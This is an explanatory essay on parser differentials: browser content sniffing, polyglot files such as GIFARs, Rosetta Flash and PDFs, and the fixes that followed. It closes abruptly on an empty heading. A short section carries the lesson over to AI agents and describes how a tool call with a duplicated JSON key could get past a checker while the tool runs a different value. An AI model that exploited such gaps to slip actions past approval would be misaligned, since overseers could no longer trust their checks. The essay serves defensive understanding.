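# When one output has several readers: what browsers and file formats learned, and what carries over to AI agents

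## Why the same bytes can mean different things to different readers

Reader disagreement occurs when two readers interpret the same data differently. A reader can be any program, person or model that interprets the data, such as a web browser, a virus scanner, someone looking at a screen or a chatbot. Security papers mostly study disagreement between parsers, the parts of programs that turn bytes or text into a structure by fixed rules, and call it a parser differential. In *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, Ali and Smith collected eighteen examples from web addresses, PDF documents, email, chat messages and phone apps, some of them more than twenty years old. Such faults are hard to find because the programs involved "may individually appear bug-free".

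Browser makers encountered this problem early and have learned a good deal about containing it. Builders of AI agents now face a version of it, because the same text from a model may go to a program that runs it, a person who approves it and another model that continues from it.

A file is only a sequence of numbers between 0 and 255. The number 80 stands for the letter P in a text file, but it may be part of the brightness of one dot in a photograph or part of an instruction in a program. A reader has to decide on a format before it can interpret the numbers.

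### How a program settles on a format

Programs use four kinds of clue to decide how to interpret bytes. The first is a label that accompanies the content. On the web this is the MIME type, a short name such as image/png or text/html, which a server sends in the Content-Type header. The second is the file extension, the ending of the file's name. The third is the opening bytes, because many formats start with a fixed signature. Every PNG image, for example, starts with the same eight bytes. The fourth is context, as when a browser that has requested subtitles for a video treats whatever comes back as subtitles.

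The clues often conflict. WHATWG's *MIME Sniffing*, a standard maintained by the main browser makers, notes that many servers send a label that does not match the content. Browsers coped by guessing the type from the bytes, which is called content sniffing. For years there was no common rule, so each browser maker had to reverse-engineer the others' guesses, with imperfect results.

Two programs can also disagree when both work as designed. *Tug-of-War* (Petsios, Tang and colleagues, 2017) describes how a desktop operating system identifies a file mainly by its extension and examines the contents only if there is no extension. A browser that follows the WHATWG standard ignores the extension of anything it fetches over the web, because extensions are easy to fake. So if a server labels a .txt file as a web page, the browser opens it as a web page. If the user then saves the file to disk under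 the same name, the operating system opens it in a text editor.

Even programs that use the same clue to a file's type may look it up in different tables. Petsios and colleagues counted 1,261 distinct MIME types in fresh installations of Windows 10, Ubuntu 16.04 and Mac OS X El Capitan, and 546 of them were not in the official register. Web servers also have no standard list for turning file extensions into MIME types. Böck points out in *Don't Sniff the MIME* that every Linux distribution keeps its own, so a website moved from one distribution to another may send some of its files with a different MIME type, or with none.

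How a program interprets a file also depends on how much of it the program reads. *Media Type Sniffing* (2011), an earlier draft from the IETF, the body that writes the internet's technical standards, had browsers examine the first 512 bytes. The WHATWG standard raises this to 1,445 but lets a browser stop sooner if the connection is slow. In principle, the same browser can therefore identify the same file as different types, depending on the speed of the network.

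### Producer, checker and acting reader

When two readers interpret the same bytes differently, it is a nuisance if a document opens in the wrong program, but it becomes a security problem if one reader's check is supposed to protect the other.

A producer makes the content, a checker decides whether it may pass, and an acting reader then uses it, for example by displaying, installing or running it. On a photo-sharing site, the producer is the user who uploads a file, the checker is the site's upload filter, and the acting reader is the browser of anyone who later views the picture. The filter's approval is useful only to the extent that it predicts how that browser will interpret the file.

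Real chains are longer. Petsios and colleagues follow a file from a server through advertising networks, firewalls and proxies to a browser, then to the disk and into other applications. Each stage may relabel the file, and the next stage cannot recover the earlier label.

A checker may also depend on another reader to identify the file first. Google's Magika is a machine-learning model that predicts a file's type so that a router can send the file to the right malware scanner. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) showed that changing a handful of bytes was enough to send malicious Word and PDF files to the wrong scanner, so even a perfect PDF scanner could miss a malicious PDF because it never received the file.

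### The overlap condition

The system is unsafe if the checker accepts even one input that a later reader treats as active content, meaning content that makes the reader do things rather than just show something.

Song's *WebBlaze* describes how a group studying browsers in 2009 turned this condition into a search procedure. The researchers modeled a website's filter as a yes-or-no test and the browser's guessing as a function that assigns each input a type. They used a solver, a program that finds values to fit a set of constraints, to find inputs that the filter accepts and the browser treats as HTML, the language of web pages.

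Suppose that every file is exactly four letters long and uses only the letters P, R and x, which makes 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible files. The upload filter accepts only pictures, and it treats any file that starts with P as a picture. It accepts 27 files, which make up the set A. The viewer runs any file that contains an R as a program and draws the rest as pictures. Only 16 of the 81 files have no R, so S, the set of files the viewer runs as programs, contains the other 65.

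A file in the overlap starts with P and has an R somewhere in the remaining three places. The filter passes all 27 files that start with P as pictures. Of these, 8 have no R, and the other 19 will run as programs, although both pieces of software follow their rules exactly.

There are several ways to repair this:

- The filter can refuse any file that contains an R. A shrinks to 8 files and the overlap is empty.
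- The viewer can run only files that start with R. S shrinks to 27 files, none of them in A.
- The site can attach the label "picture" to everything it has accepted, and the viewer can obey the label. Nothing that arrives under that label will run, whatever letters it contains.

The stricter filter is the most fragile repair, though it looks the easiest, because it fits only one viewer. If the site later adds a second viewer that runs any file ending in x, that viewer will run 4 of the 8 files the strict filter still accepts. With several acting readers, A must not overlap any reader's S, and whoever writes the filter can ensure this only for readers they know about. Learning a reader's rules can take work. Internet Explorer 7 and Safari 3.1 were closed-source, so Song's group had to reconstruct their guessing rules from the compiled code.

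Nor is a small overlap much comfort. Ordinary holiday photographs may almost never fall into it, but an attacker chooses the file.

### Guesses, double formats and differing details

Readers come to disagree in three main ways, and the repairs differ.

The toy viewer is an example of guessing, in which a reader ignores the label, or has none, and infers the format from the content. In *Abusing File Processing in Malware Detectors for Fun and Profit*, Jana and Shmatikov gave the name "chameleon" to attacks that trick a malware detector into guessing the wrong file type. They distinguished these from "werewolf" attacks, in which the detector treats the file as the right type but parses it differently from the application that will open it.

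Some files satisfy two formats at once, so neither reading is wrong. Magazinius, Rios and Sabelfeld (2013), in *Polyglots*, define a polyglot as a program that is valid in more than one programming language, and the word now covers files in general. Petsios and colleagues mention a file that is a valid GIF image and also contains JavaScript, the scripting language of the web. A checker that reports only that the file is a valid GIF is correct but has stopped too early. *On the Abuse and Detection of Polyglot Files* (2024) recounts Jana and Shmatikov's finding that ambiguous files got past 20 of 36 malware detectors. Their explanation was that a detector may stop at the first format that matches and look for malware only in that one.

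Finally, two readers may agree on the format but differ over its details. A web address can carry named values, and the same name can appear twice. Ali and Smith note that when this happens, the Go language's standard web library returns the first value, while Django, a Python framework for building websites, returns the last. Both behaviours are documented, so neither is a bug in the ordinary sense. But a site that checks requests with one and acts on them with the other still has a security hole.

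Android had a security hole because two parsers could read the same app differently. An Android app is an archive of files, and the archive format permits two files with the same name. One parser verified the app's signature and another installed the app. When two files shared a name, one parser used the last and the other used the first, so the phone could verify one file and install another.

One of the readers that disagree may also be a person. In a 2003 flaw in Internet Explorer, the code that displayed a web address stopped at a special character, but the code that fetched the page kept reading. The user saw the name of a trusted site while visiting a different one.

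Real attacks mix these causes, as Ali and Smith say of their own categories, but the distinction still helps in choosing a repair. A label that every reader obeys ends the guessing. It also removes most of the danger of a double-format file, because readers use only one of the formats. It does not stop two programs that both know they are reading a web address from extracting different values from it.

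### Why some mistakes are harmless

File formats differ in authority, meaning what a reader will let the content do. If a browser mistakes a JPEG image for a PNG, the worst likely result is that the picture won't appear, barring bugs in the image-drawing code, but if it mistakes the JPEG for a web page, it may run any script inside.

The 2011 IETF draft called plain text and JPEG low-privilege types and HTML a high-privilege type, and its table of signatures marked most types as either "safe" or "scriptable". The WHATWG standard keeps this distinction. A browser may use the first bytes to correct one image type to another, but it may not reclassify content with an ordinary image label as HTML. It may reclassify content labelled as plain text as unidentified binary data, but never as a scriptable type.

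A format's authority depends on what the reader does with it, and its name is a poor guide to that. SVG, a format for drawings, has a label that begins with "image", but WHATWG counts it as scriptable, along with other formats built on XML, a general-purpose markup language. PDF is also on the scriptable list. The IETF table lists PostScript, a full programming language for describing printed pages, as safe, presumably because browsers do not run it with a website's authority.

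On the web, a page's authority depends on its origin, which is the combination of its scheme (such as HTTPS), host and port. In *Web Browser Security*, Shmatikov describes the rule that browsers enforce, which is that a page can read the properties only of documents from the same origin. A script on a stranger's site therefore cannot read a user's mail on another site.

Cross-site scripting defeats that separation by getting the trusted site to deliver the attacker's script. Böck describes two ways this happens. Usually, the site copies a visitor's input into one of its pages without cleaning it. In a less familiar method, the attacker gets the site to serve a whole file that browsers treat as HTML. Either way, the script runs in the site's origin. According to *Content Sniffing with Comma Chameleon* (2016), the attacker can then impersonate the user on that site, read the user's data and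 act in the user's name.

A browser's wrong guess about an uploaded photograph can lead to a stolen account. Even if the site is honest and correctly labels the file as an image, the browser may treat it as a web page. According to the IETF draft, the browser has then "created a privilege escalation vulnerability in the server".

### From uploaded files to agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools. The model only produces output, typically text. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, reads that output, runs any tool calls in it, adds the results to the model's next input and shows the user what is happening.

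A tool call is a part of the output that the harness reads as a request to run a program. It gives the tool's name and the values to pass to it, usually in JSON, a simple text format for named values. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and its messages are also written in JSON. An MCP server lists its tools and the values each one takes, and any harness that follows the standard can call them.

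An agent's output resembles an uploaded file in that the developer of the harness did not write it, just as the photo site did not take the photograph. Strangers may also have influenced the output, because the model may have just read their web pages or emails, and what it reads affects what it writes. The harness is like the honest server that passes on other people's content.

The output also follows the same kind of path, in which a filter or an approving person checks it before readers with very different authority act on it. A chat window displays a sentence, while a harness may delete a file. The overlap condition therefore applies unchanged, where A is the set of outputs the checker lets through and S is the set that some later reader will execute. The Go and Django problem can recur almost exactly because the JSON standard, as Ali and Smith note, recommends but does not require unique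 names within an object. If a tool call repeats a name, the checker may approve one value and the tool may run with the other.

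## How browsers' guessing became a security hole, and how it was closed

Server software caused some of the mislabelling that led browsers to guess. Some older installations of the Apache web server labelled any file they did not recognise as plain text, so a browser that followed the label would display the raw bytes of a video or an archive. Other servers labelled GIF images as HTML. About 1% of responses had no label, according to *Grammar and Model Extraction for Security Applications using Dynamic Program Binary Analysis* (Caballero Bayerri, 2010).

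The HTTP standard of the time allowed a browser to guess a file's type only when the server hadn't sent one. In 2007, *internet explorer facilitates cross site scripting* criticized Internet Explorer for guessing first and ignoring the server's label. Users liked the result because pages that looked broken in other browsers worked. According to Caballero Bayerri, once one browser displayed mislabelled sites correctly, its competitors had to do the same or lose users.

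Guessing also hid the mistakes that had made it necessary. A site owner who tested a misconfigured server in Internet Explorer saw nothing wrong, so, as *the hazards of mime sniffing* (2007) points out, nobody bothered to fix the servers that showed gibberish to people using other browsers.

Chrome's makers studied their rivals' guesses before writing their own rules. A blog post reproduces the guessing code from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and the comments at the top begin with a survey of how Internet Explorer 7, Firefox 2 and Safari handled the same responses. The rivals' rules differed a good deal, as Internet Explorer 7 had signatures for 32 types and Safari 3.1 for only 10.

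Internet Explorer was especially likely to treat files as HTML. Certain tags in the first few hundred bytes were enough to make it read nearly any file as a web page, even an image with the tags inside a comment that no image viewer would display. It also ran active content served under a very wide range of content types, because it kept a list of types to refuse instead of a list of types to allow. Simon Willison's *14th April 2008* (2008) links to tests that found 696 such types.

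### Searching for the overlap with a solver

By 2007 several people had built images by hand that Internet Explorer ran as web pages. Nobody had worked out which file types were affected in which browsers, or whether sites' existing defences worked. Adam Barth, Juan Caballero and Dawn Song studied these questions in *Secure Content Sniffing for Web Browsers* (2009) by modelling the guessing rules of four major browsers.

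Caballero Bayerri's thesis explains how the group reconstructed the rules of the two closed-source browsers, Internet Explorer 7 and Safari 3.1:

1. Run the browser's guessing function on an ordinary file and record every condition it tests on the way to an answer, such as whether the label is text/plain or whether the file contains a certain tag. Together these conditions describe all the inputs that would take the same path through the code.
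2. Reverse one of the conditions and have a solver find an input that fits the altered list.
3. Run the function on the new input, record its path, and repeat.

The paths that end in the answer "HTML", joined by "or", make up a model of what the browser treats as HTML.

Guessing code spends most of its time comparing pieces of text. When the tool followed each comparison letter by letter, 61.6% of the conditions it recorded came from inside standard text-handling functions and gave no information about the browser's rules. The group therefore had the tool treat each comparison as a single condition, so it could cover more of the guessing code in the same time.

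The researchers started from seven files of different types and ran the tool for six hours on each. It found 1,558 paths through Safari's code and 948 through Internet Explorer's. Internet Explorer's paths took longer to work out because they averaged 212 branches, against 12 for Safari, so its lower count does not mean that its code was simpler. About 12% of Safari's paths and 9% of Internet Explorer's ended in HTML.

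The upload filters' source code was public, so the group wrote those models by hand. It then used the solver to search for the overlap, as in the four-letter toy example. Any file the solver finds can be tested in the real browser, so a positive result is reliable. Finding no file is weaker evidence, because six hours may not be enough to find every path.

One of the filters came from the Unix "file" tool, which identifies files by their signatures. PHP, a language many websites are written in, uses the same signatures, so many sites' filters inherited them. Against this filter, the solver found dangerous files of six types for each browser. PostScript, AIFF audio, GIF, TIFF and MPEG video were affected in both, XML only in Internet Explorer, and PNG only in Safari. A developer who tested uploads in only one of the two browsers would have missed a type.

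### Two sites and their mismatched rules

HotCRP is a program that academic conferences use to collect and review papers. It accepted PDF and PostScript files, which it recognised by their first few characters. Internet Explorer 7 recognised HTML by tags that could appear further in. PostScript allows comments near the top of a file, so a PostScript file with HTML tags in a comment could satisfy both rules.

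An author could submit such a file as a paper. When a reviewer opened it in Internet Explorer, the browser would run its script with HotCRP's authority, and the script could give the paper a glowing review and a high score in the reviewer's name. This is why the 2009 study's title ends with "or How to Stop Papers from Reviewing Themselves". The solver found no file that worked against HotCRP in Safari 3.1.

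Wikipedia was a harder target because its developers knew about the problem and had put three checks in place. The first compared the file with signatures of permitted types. The second searched the first 1,024 bytes for forbidden HTML tags, and the third searched for JavaScript. Caballero Bayerri describes how a file could pass all three:

- Wikipedia's test for a GIF was shorter than Internet Explorer's, so a file could count as a GIF for Wikipedia but not for the browser.
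- Wikipedia's list of forbidden tags had 8 of the 33 that it needed.
- The search for JavaScript missed one of the ways in which a page can carry a script.

The GIF mismatch is the most instructive. Song's slides note that Internet Explorer checked for a GIF before it looked for HTML, so a genuine GIF was safe. The attack worked because the browser was stricter than the filter about what counts as a GIF. When the file failed the browser's test, the browser went on to look for HTML tags and found them. A stricter check in the reader that acts on a file helps only if that reader safely handles the files that fail it.

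Wikipedia was partly protected because it served uploads from a separate domain. But MediaWiki, the software behind it, also ran more than 750 other English-language sites. By default, MediaWiki served uploads from the same domain as the rest of the site. The researchers confirmed both attacks on their own installations, and Wikipedia improved its filter after they reported the problem.

No filter could keep up with every browser, and sites had few alternatives, so a lasting fix had to come from the browsers. A Chromium developer's note from January 2009 listed only two alternatives for sites: keep uploads on a different origin, or send a header that makes the browser download the file instead of displaying it.

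### Never guess, or guess safely

The obvious fix is for browsers to stop guessing. Song estimated that this would break about 1% of HTTP responses, the same share that arrived without a label. Responses with a wrong label would presumably add to that.

Even one percent is a problem for the first browser to stop guessing, because if a page works in Internet Explorer and fails in Firefox, the user blames Firefox. The other evidence from the period is anecdotal and mixed. In *life without MIME type sniffing?*, a 2008 post from W3C, the web's main standards body, a developer who had tried a copy of Firefox without guessing remembered "a lot of broken sites". Another had stopped SimplePie, a tool for reading news feeds, from overriding plain-text labels, and almost nothing broke. Eric Lawrence, who managed security for Internet Explorer, warned that even heavy users see only a small fraction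 of the web, particularly since so much of it is on private networks.

Barth, Caballero and Song proposed that browsers go on guessing under two rules.

The first rule is that a browser may reinterpret content only as a type of equal or lower authority. A site can then protect itself by labelling its uploads as images, whatever bytes they contain.

The second is to use signatures that recognise HTML only by how a file starts, and to ensure that no opening matches both HTML and another format. A file with a valid PostScript opening then cannot count as HTML, even if HTML tags follow. This protects sites like HotCRP that check the opening bytes of an upload, even if the label later goes missing.

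Under the second rule, browser makers have to choose which opening tags mark a file as HTML. A longer list makes more unlabelled pages work but also gives attackers more files that will run. Barth had figures from Chrome users who had agreed to share statistics, and he discussed them with Boris Zbarsky, who worked on Firefox. Among responses with a missing or meaningless label, the "script" tag appeared 6,899 times as often as the "body" tag. Chrome's list aimed to keep 99.999% of pages working. Zbarsky (2009) was willing to trim Firefox's list a little but was unsure what harm the extra tags did. Two browser makers could end up with different lists even when they were sharing data.

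Chrome adopted both rules in full and shipped them to millions of users. Internet Explorer 8 adopted the first in part and stopped treating images as HTML. The HTML5 working group adopted the principles, and the algorithm went into the IETF draft and then the WHATWG standard. Internet Explorer was the slowest to follow. In March 2012, a colleague at PayPal circulated a report of a content-sniffing hole that affected Gmail, and Barth (2012) replied that Internet Explorer could "just implement" the standard to avoid such vulnerabilities.

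Some specialists doubted that any guessing could be safe. In December 2009 Julian Reschke asked whether the draft would sometimes cause plain text to be treated as HTML. Thompson (2009) answered from memory that W3C's architecture group had worked through the draft in September and concluded that the draft ruled this out.

Michal Zalewski raised a deeper objection in a 2014 exchange with Hickson. Some formats have a distinctive signature and others, such as plain text, have none. A user who controls the start of a plain-text file can put another format's signature there, and refining the signatures won't prevent this. Hickson agreed, and answered that the browser would have to check the label first, which works only when there is a label. Zalewski also objected more broadly that nearly every past attempt to second-guess labels, whether by sketchy rules of thumb or by well-defined algorithms,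 had created security problems that were hard to fix.

### The current algorithm on four responses

The WHATWG standard now fixes the order in which a browser considers the label and the bytes. For a page that the user opens directly, the browser goes through these steps and stops at the first that settles the type:

1. If the label is HTML or XML, keep it.
2. If the label is missing or meaningless, such as "unknown/unknown", guess from the bytes. If the server sent nosniff, leave HTML, XML and PDF out of the possible answers.
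3. If the server sent nosniff, keep the label.
4. If the label is one that the old Apache bug produced, decide only between plain text and unidentified binary data.
5. If the label is an image type, look for an image signature and use the type it indicates.
6. Do the same for audio and video.
7. Otherwise, keep the label.

Four responses show what the order achieves.

| Response | Type without nosniff | Type with nosniff |
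|---|---|---|
| HTML markup labelled image/png | image/png | image/png |
| GIF image labelled image/png | image/gif | image/png |
| HTML markup with no label | text/html | text/plain |
| Binary data with an affected text/plain label | application/octet-stream | text/plain |

The markup labelled image/png is the attack from 2007. Without nosniff, it reaches step 5, where the browser compares its opening bytes with the signatures of the common image formats. None match, so the browser keeps the image/png label, tries to draw a PNG and fails. The script never runs, because HTML was not a possible answer at any step.

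The GIF also reaches step 5, but here a signature matches and the browser corrects the type, which is what guessing was meant to do. With nosniff, step 3 keeps the wrong label, but only when a user opens the file directly. For a picture embedded in a page, the standard has a separate procedure that checks the signature and ignores nosniff, so the type becomes image/gif with or without nosniff.

Unlabelled markup stops at step 2, where the browser ignores any leading spaces and compares what follows with 17 HTML openings. If one matches, the browser treats the response as a web page and runs its scripts with the site's authority. With nosniff, the browser skips that comparison and checks for the signatures of images, audio, video, archives and a few other formats. If none match, it looks for any of 27 byte values that rarely occur in text. Ordinary markup contains none of them, so the browser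 shows the source code as plain text.

A guess can therefore still produce active content only when the label is missing. The rule against raising authority can't apply then, because no label sets a limit.

The old Apache bug explains the last row. It produced one of four labels, and the standard uses their exact spelling to recognise the faulty server. If the label is "text/plain" with some other character encoding, the browser accepts it. If the label is one of the four, the browser searches the response for the same 27 byte values. When it finds one, it reclassifies the response as application/octet-stream, the general label for unidentified binary data, which browsers normally offer to download. With nosniff, step 3 comes first, so the browser accepts even a wrong label and the user gets the screen of gibberish.

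Under the standard, browsers may add new types to the table of signatures but should not add patterns for types already in it, since another way to recognise HTML could reopen the hole. Servo, an independent browser engine, follows this design closely. Its *mime classifier.rs* takes one flag for nosniff and another for the Apache bug.

### What nosniff covers

Microsoft introduced nosniff so that a site could opt out of guessing. Its first version, in 2008, was the parameter "authoritative=true", added to the label. The second test release of Internet Explorer 8 replaced this with a separate header, X-Content-Type-Options, whose value is nosniff.

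Microsoft promised in its announcement that the header would stop the browser from guessing a type other than the declared one. Taylor tested this in September 2008 and found that the header stopped plain text from becoming HTML, but found no other case in which it had any effect. When Barth (2009) told the HTTP working group that Internet Explorer 8 and Chrome let servers opt out, Ian Hickson corrected him, saying that servers could do so only in certain cases, which did not include images.

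Its present effect depends on what the browser wants the content for.

Besides stopping the browser from guessing, nosniff makes it refuse any script not labelled as a JavaScript type and any style sheet not labelled text/css, according to MDN's *X-Content-Type-Options header*, a reference for web developers. Microsoft's *Reducing MIME type security risks* describes the same rule for Internet Explorer. An attacker who uploads a file labelled as an image therefore cannot get a page to load it as a script.

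Browsers were slow to enforce nosniff everywhere. *Large-Scale Analysis of Style Injection by Relative Path Overwrite* (2018) examined an attack in which a browser loads a web page as if it were a style sheet. The page is labeled text/html, so a browser that honors nosniff should block it. Internet Explorer did, but Chrome appeared to ignore the header. The attack depended largely on quirks mode, in which browsers imitate older, more lenient browsers to keep old pages working.

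Images remain exempt from nosniff. According to an earlier version of MDN, quoted by Böck, applying it to them proved incompatible with existing websites. The exemption does little harm, because an image gains no extra privileges when the browser treats it as a different image type.

According to MDN's current text, when a user opens a response directly, the browser uses the declared type without examining the content. For uploaded files, the header matters most in this case, because an attacker can send someone a link. Browsers also took longest to agree on how to handle this case.

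### Files without a label

In 2018 and 2019 Hanno Böck showed that attackers could still exploit missing labels in practical attacks on websites. A site may decide which uploads to accept by their file extension, and rely on the server to choose a label based on that extension. If the server's table has no entry for the extension, the server sends no label and the browser guesses the file's type.

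Joomla, a system for managing websites, accepted files with the extension .xcf, an image format missing from the table in the Fedora version of Linux. Joomla checked uploads for HTML, but according to Böck's slides *MIME Types, XSS as a module and XSS as a standard*, the check relied on a library whose rules for recognising HTML differed from the browsers'. An attacker could therefore write a page that a browser would recognise as HTML but the library would not. Joomla mitigated the problem in version 3.9.3.

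Mailman, a program for running mailing lists, had a similar hole in its public archives. It saved attachments without an extension as .obj files, for which most Linux distributions had no label. The developers fixed this by changing the extension to .bin, which every major distribution labels as application/octet-stream, so they did not need a better way to detect HTML.

Nosniff should have protected visitors to such sites even before these repairs. Böck tested unlabelled HTML sent with nosniff and found that Chrome displayed it as text and Safari downloaded it, while Firefox and Edge rendered it as a web page. In a 2018 bug report to Mozilla, Böck called this one of the most dangerous situations in which a browser can guess. Mozilla accepted that Firefox was wrong, but Microsoft replied that the impact was minimal and did not justify a fix.

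Firefox had applied nosniff to scripts and style sheets since version 50, but took several attempts to extend it to pages. When its developers tried, a Microsoft page that arrived with nosniff and no label stopped displaying properly, according to a discussion on Mozilla's bug tracker. Firefox 72 then turned guessing back on for that combination, and Böck objected that this undid a security feature. Firefox 75, released in April 2020, applied nosniff to page loads. Mozilla announced that if a page with nosniff had no label, Firefox would show it as plain text or offer to download it.

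Complaints continued. When another page broke, a Mozilla developer asked whether guessing could come back for page loads, but a colleague noticed that the server itself had sent the nosniff header. Site owners often add the header because a security checklist recommends it, without checking that their labels are correct, and the browser then gets the blame.

Servers can also guess a file's type, and nosniff doesn't prevent this. Apache has an optional module, mod_mime_magic, that examines the first bytes of a file with an unfamiliar extension and supplies a label. If the bytes resemble HTML, the server labels the file as HTML, and the browser accepts that label at step 1. Customers on shared hosting could not turn the module off, because it applied to the whole server. Böck found that the Caddy web server also guessed by default, using a function from the Go language's standard library. The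 library's 2026 source code still follows the WHATWG patterns. Rules meant to limit the damage from guessing in a browser can therefore do harm in a server, because the server sends its uncertain guess as an authoritative label.

Böck preferred that servers send a safe default label with every file they do not recognise. The nginx web server already does this. Apache had a setting for it but removed it in version 2.4, in keeping with W3C guidance against default labels. When Böck raised this with W3C, Fielding (2019) replied that a default does not avoid the problem, because it "just encourages browsers to sniff" whenever they see that default.

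Fielding's objection has a historical basis, as browsers learned to distrust text/plain because old Apache servers attached it to all kinds of files. But the objection is weaker under the present algorithm. Even when a browser distrusts one of the four Apache labels, it can only treat the file as plain text or unidentified binary data, and neither will run. Under these rules, a default label would have stopped the attacks on Joomla and Mailman, though some files would have downloaded when they should have displayed.

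The gap that Böck found in 2018 has since closed. Edge moved to Chromium's engine in 2020, and Firefox's source code from April 2026 includes tests that check that it respects nosniff for pages with missing, mismatched or nonsensical labels. Unlabelled audio can still play under nosniff. In *X-Content-Type-Options*, sjoerd-mozilla reported this as a bug in Firefox 108, but the standard allows it because step 2 excludes only the types that can run scripts. Without the header, browsers still differ over some unlabelled responses. In *MIME sniffing guesses HTML when blink and webkit choose text/plain*, islamrzayev26 reports that Firefox has treated them as HTML, while Chrome and Safari have treated them as plain text.

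## How one file can be valid in two formats, and what was done about it

The repairs to content sniffing covered only browsers. PDF viewers, the Java and Flash plug-ins and desktop programs also opened files from the web, and some of them ignored the server's label. This left them open to attack by polyglot files, which are valid in two or more formats.

### Where formats leave room

Two formats can share a file only if one has space for the other's data. Albertini's *Abusing file formats; or, Corkami, the Novella* catalogues these spaces, many of which exist for good reasons.

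Most formats require their signature at the first byte, so one file can't normally be valid in two of them. Archives are the main exception. A ZIP archive has its index near the end, which saved people from swapping floppy disks when an archive filled several of them. Programs look for the index there, so other data can come before the archive. PDF readers also start from the end, so that an editor can save changes by adding them to the file. The PDF signature is supposed to come first, but readers long accepted it anywhere in the first kilobyte.

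Many formats have an end marker, and most readers stop there and ignore whatever follows. They could easily check for extra data after the marker. Readers of compiled Java classes and of BPG, a compact image format, reject files that have any.

Other data can also fit in the middle of a file. Some formats allow comments, and disk images and tape archives contain a lot of padding. Other formats consist of labelled blocks, and readers skip any block they do not recognise so that old software can open newer files. Albertini shows a PNG image with an extra block that contains sound.

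Albertini sorted polyglots into four kinds, which Koch, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Where the Polyglots Are*, summarise:

- In a stack, one file follows the other.
- In a parasite, one file sits inside a comment of the other.
- In a zipper, each file sits inside the other's comments.
- In a cavity, one file fills padding in the other.

Attackers mostly use stacks, which are the simplest to make, and parasites, which suit image formats because these usually allow comments. Zippers are rare because both formats must allow comments.

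### An image that was also a Java program

In 2008, browsers could use a Java plug-in to run applets, small programs embedded in web pages. An applet usually came as a JAR file, an archive built on the ZIP format. The plug-in let an applet connect only to the site that had served it. Image viewers read a GIF from the start and Java read a JAR from the end, so one file could be both. Its discoverers called such a file a GIFAR.

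In *SUN Fixes GIFARs*, Rios (2008) describes a test on Picasa, Google's photo site. Google confirmed that the upload was a valid GIF and published it. A page Rios controlled then loaded the picture as an applet. Java treated the applet as coming from Google, so the applet could send requests to Google with the victim's login cookies. In the test, it fetched the victim's contact list.

Google served uploaded pictures from a separate domain as a precaution. But that domain was only another name for google.com, so the same picture was also available at a google.com address.

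Sun, which then owned Java, released a patch in December 2008. Rios later said in a mailing-list exchange with Evans (2010) that Sun had tightened the rules for JAR files that arrive over a network, which made it harder to hide one at the end of another file. As far as Rios knew, the new rules did not apply to JAR files on the user's own disk. The patch also did not fix other companies' plug-ins. Red Hat found the same vulnerability in IcedTea-Web, an open-source Java plug-in, whose developers did not fix it until 2013.

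Rios mostly blamed websites, because a site that serves a stranger's file from its own domain gives that file the site's authority. The recommended fix was a separate domain for uploads. A commenter objected that this would not have stopped the demonstrated attack if both domains shared a server, because Java let an applet request pages from other sites on the same server.

Java still has a check that a JAR file starts with the ZIP signature, although no public record connects it with GIFAR. In November 2024 a developer, Bjørsnøs (2024), asked on a mailing list what the check was for. The bug report that had introduced it was not public, and the check ran only alongside Java's security manager, a system for restricting untrusted code that the project was about to disable permanently. OpenJDK's *URLClassLoader may check that a JAR file starts with a local file header* explains that the ZIP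 format does not forbid other data before the archive, so the check can reject legitimate files. The OpenJDK developers kept the check but left it off by default because they thought turning it on for everyone "could have some regression risks".

### Text that was also a Flash file

An attacker does not always need to upload a file. Before browsers had a safer method, many sites shared data through JSONP. The requesting page chose a function name, and the server began its response with that name, followed by the data in brackets. This let anyone choose how the response began. Servers usually limited the name to letters, digits and a few punctuation marks, which seemed to prevent anyone from using it to send a program.

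In 2014 Michele Spagnuolo, an engineer at Google, showed that a working Flash file could consist entirely of letters and digits. An attacker could supply such a file as the function name. The trusted site would send it back, and Flash Player would run it with that site's authority. HITB's conference talk announcement, *Abusing JSONP with Rosetta Flash*, says Google had recently fixed several of its domains, including the one that handles logins, but Twitter, Instagram, Tumblr and eBay were still vulnerable.

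Adobe's first fix, released in July 2014, checked the characters at the start of each file. If all of them could appear in a function name, Flash Player refused to run the file. In *Adobe fixed Rosetta Flash today*, Spagnuolo reports two mistakes in this rule. Adobe had assumed that function names could not contain a dollar sign, but many servers allowed it. Flash Player also took an opening bracket as evidence that the file was safe, although the server adds one after the name.

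With the second fix, which came in August, Flash Player ran any file the server had labelled as Flash. It searched roughly the first 4,100 bytes of any other file for a byte outside ASCII, the 128-character set that covers English text, and refused the file if it found none. Adobe no longer had to know which characters each server allowed. The rule presumably broke very little, because ordinary Flash files are binary and would nearly always contain such a byte.

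### PDF and the list of forbidden beginnings

Magazinius and colleagues gave PDF as the prime example of a dangerous format on the web. PDF readers were unusually tolerant, and a PDF can contain scripts and send requests.

The researchers studied two kinds of attack. In syntax injection, the attacker inserts pieces of PDF into a response that a trusted site generates, so that a PDF reader accepts the response as a document. In content smuggling, the attacker uploads a PDF disguised as something harmless to the trusted site. Either attack can leak data from the site or send the site requests in the user's name. Five of the hundred most visited websites were vulnerable to syntax injection, and two major cloud storage services for businesses were vulnerable to content smuggling.

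Adobe had made its reader stricter in January 2013, before this work appeared. In the 2023 support thread *adobe acrobat reader could not open file*, an Adobe employee says that Acrobat used to open any file with the PDF signature somewhere in the first 1,024 bytes, without checking what came before it. Since versions 10.1.5 and 11.0.01, the employee says, it has refused files that do not start correctly.

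Albertini describes a narrower rule: Adobe Reader kept a list of other formats' signatures and refused any PDF that began with one of them. This account is probably more accurate, because it gives examples of files that got through. The JPEG entry contained the bytes that JPEG files usually start with, rather than the shorter signature the format requires, so an unusual JPEG could still double as a PDF until Adobe corrected the entry in 2014. BPG was too new to be on the list, so the journal that published Albertini's article was able to release the whole issue as a file that was both a BPG image and a PDF.

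Someone has to add every new format to such a list by hand. Albertini suggested that Adobe instead require the PDF signature within the first 64 bytes. Most recent formats put essential data in their opening bytes, so this would have stopped many combinations that nobody had yet thought of.

Strictness also inconvenienced users. Adobe's *Error about Unsupported file type or damaged file in Acrobat X* says the product may refuse malformed PDFs for security reasons, but the on-screen message says only that the file is unsupported or damaged, so a user can't tell whether it is dangerous, badly made or broken in transit.

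The new rules did not end PDF attacks either. In 2016, *Content Sniffing with Comma Chameleon* explored ways for an attacker who controlled part of a harmless JSON or spreadsheet response to do as much damage as cross-site scripting, by getting software to read the response as a PDF.

### Medical images with a free space at the front

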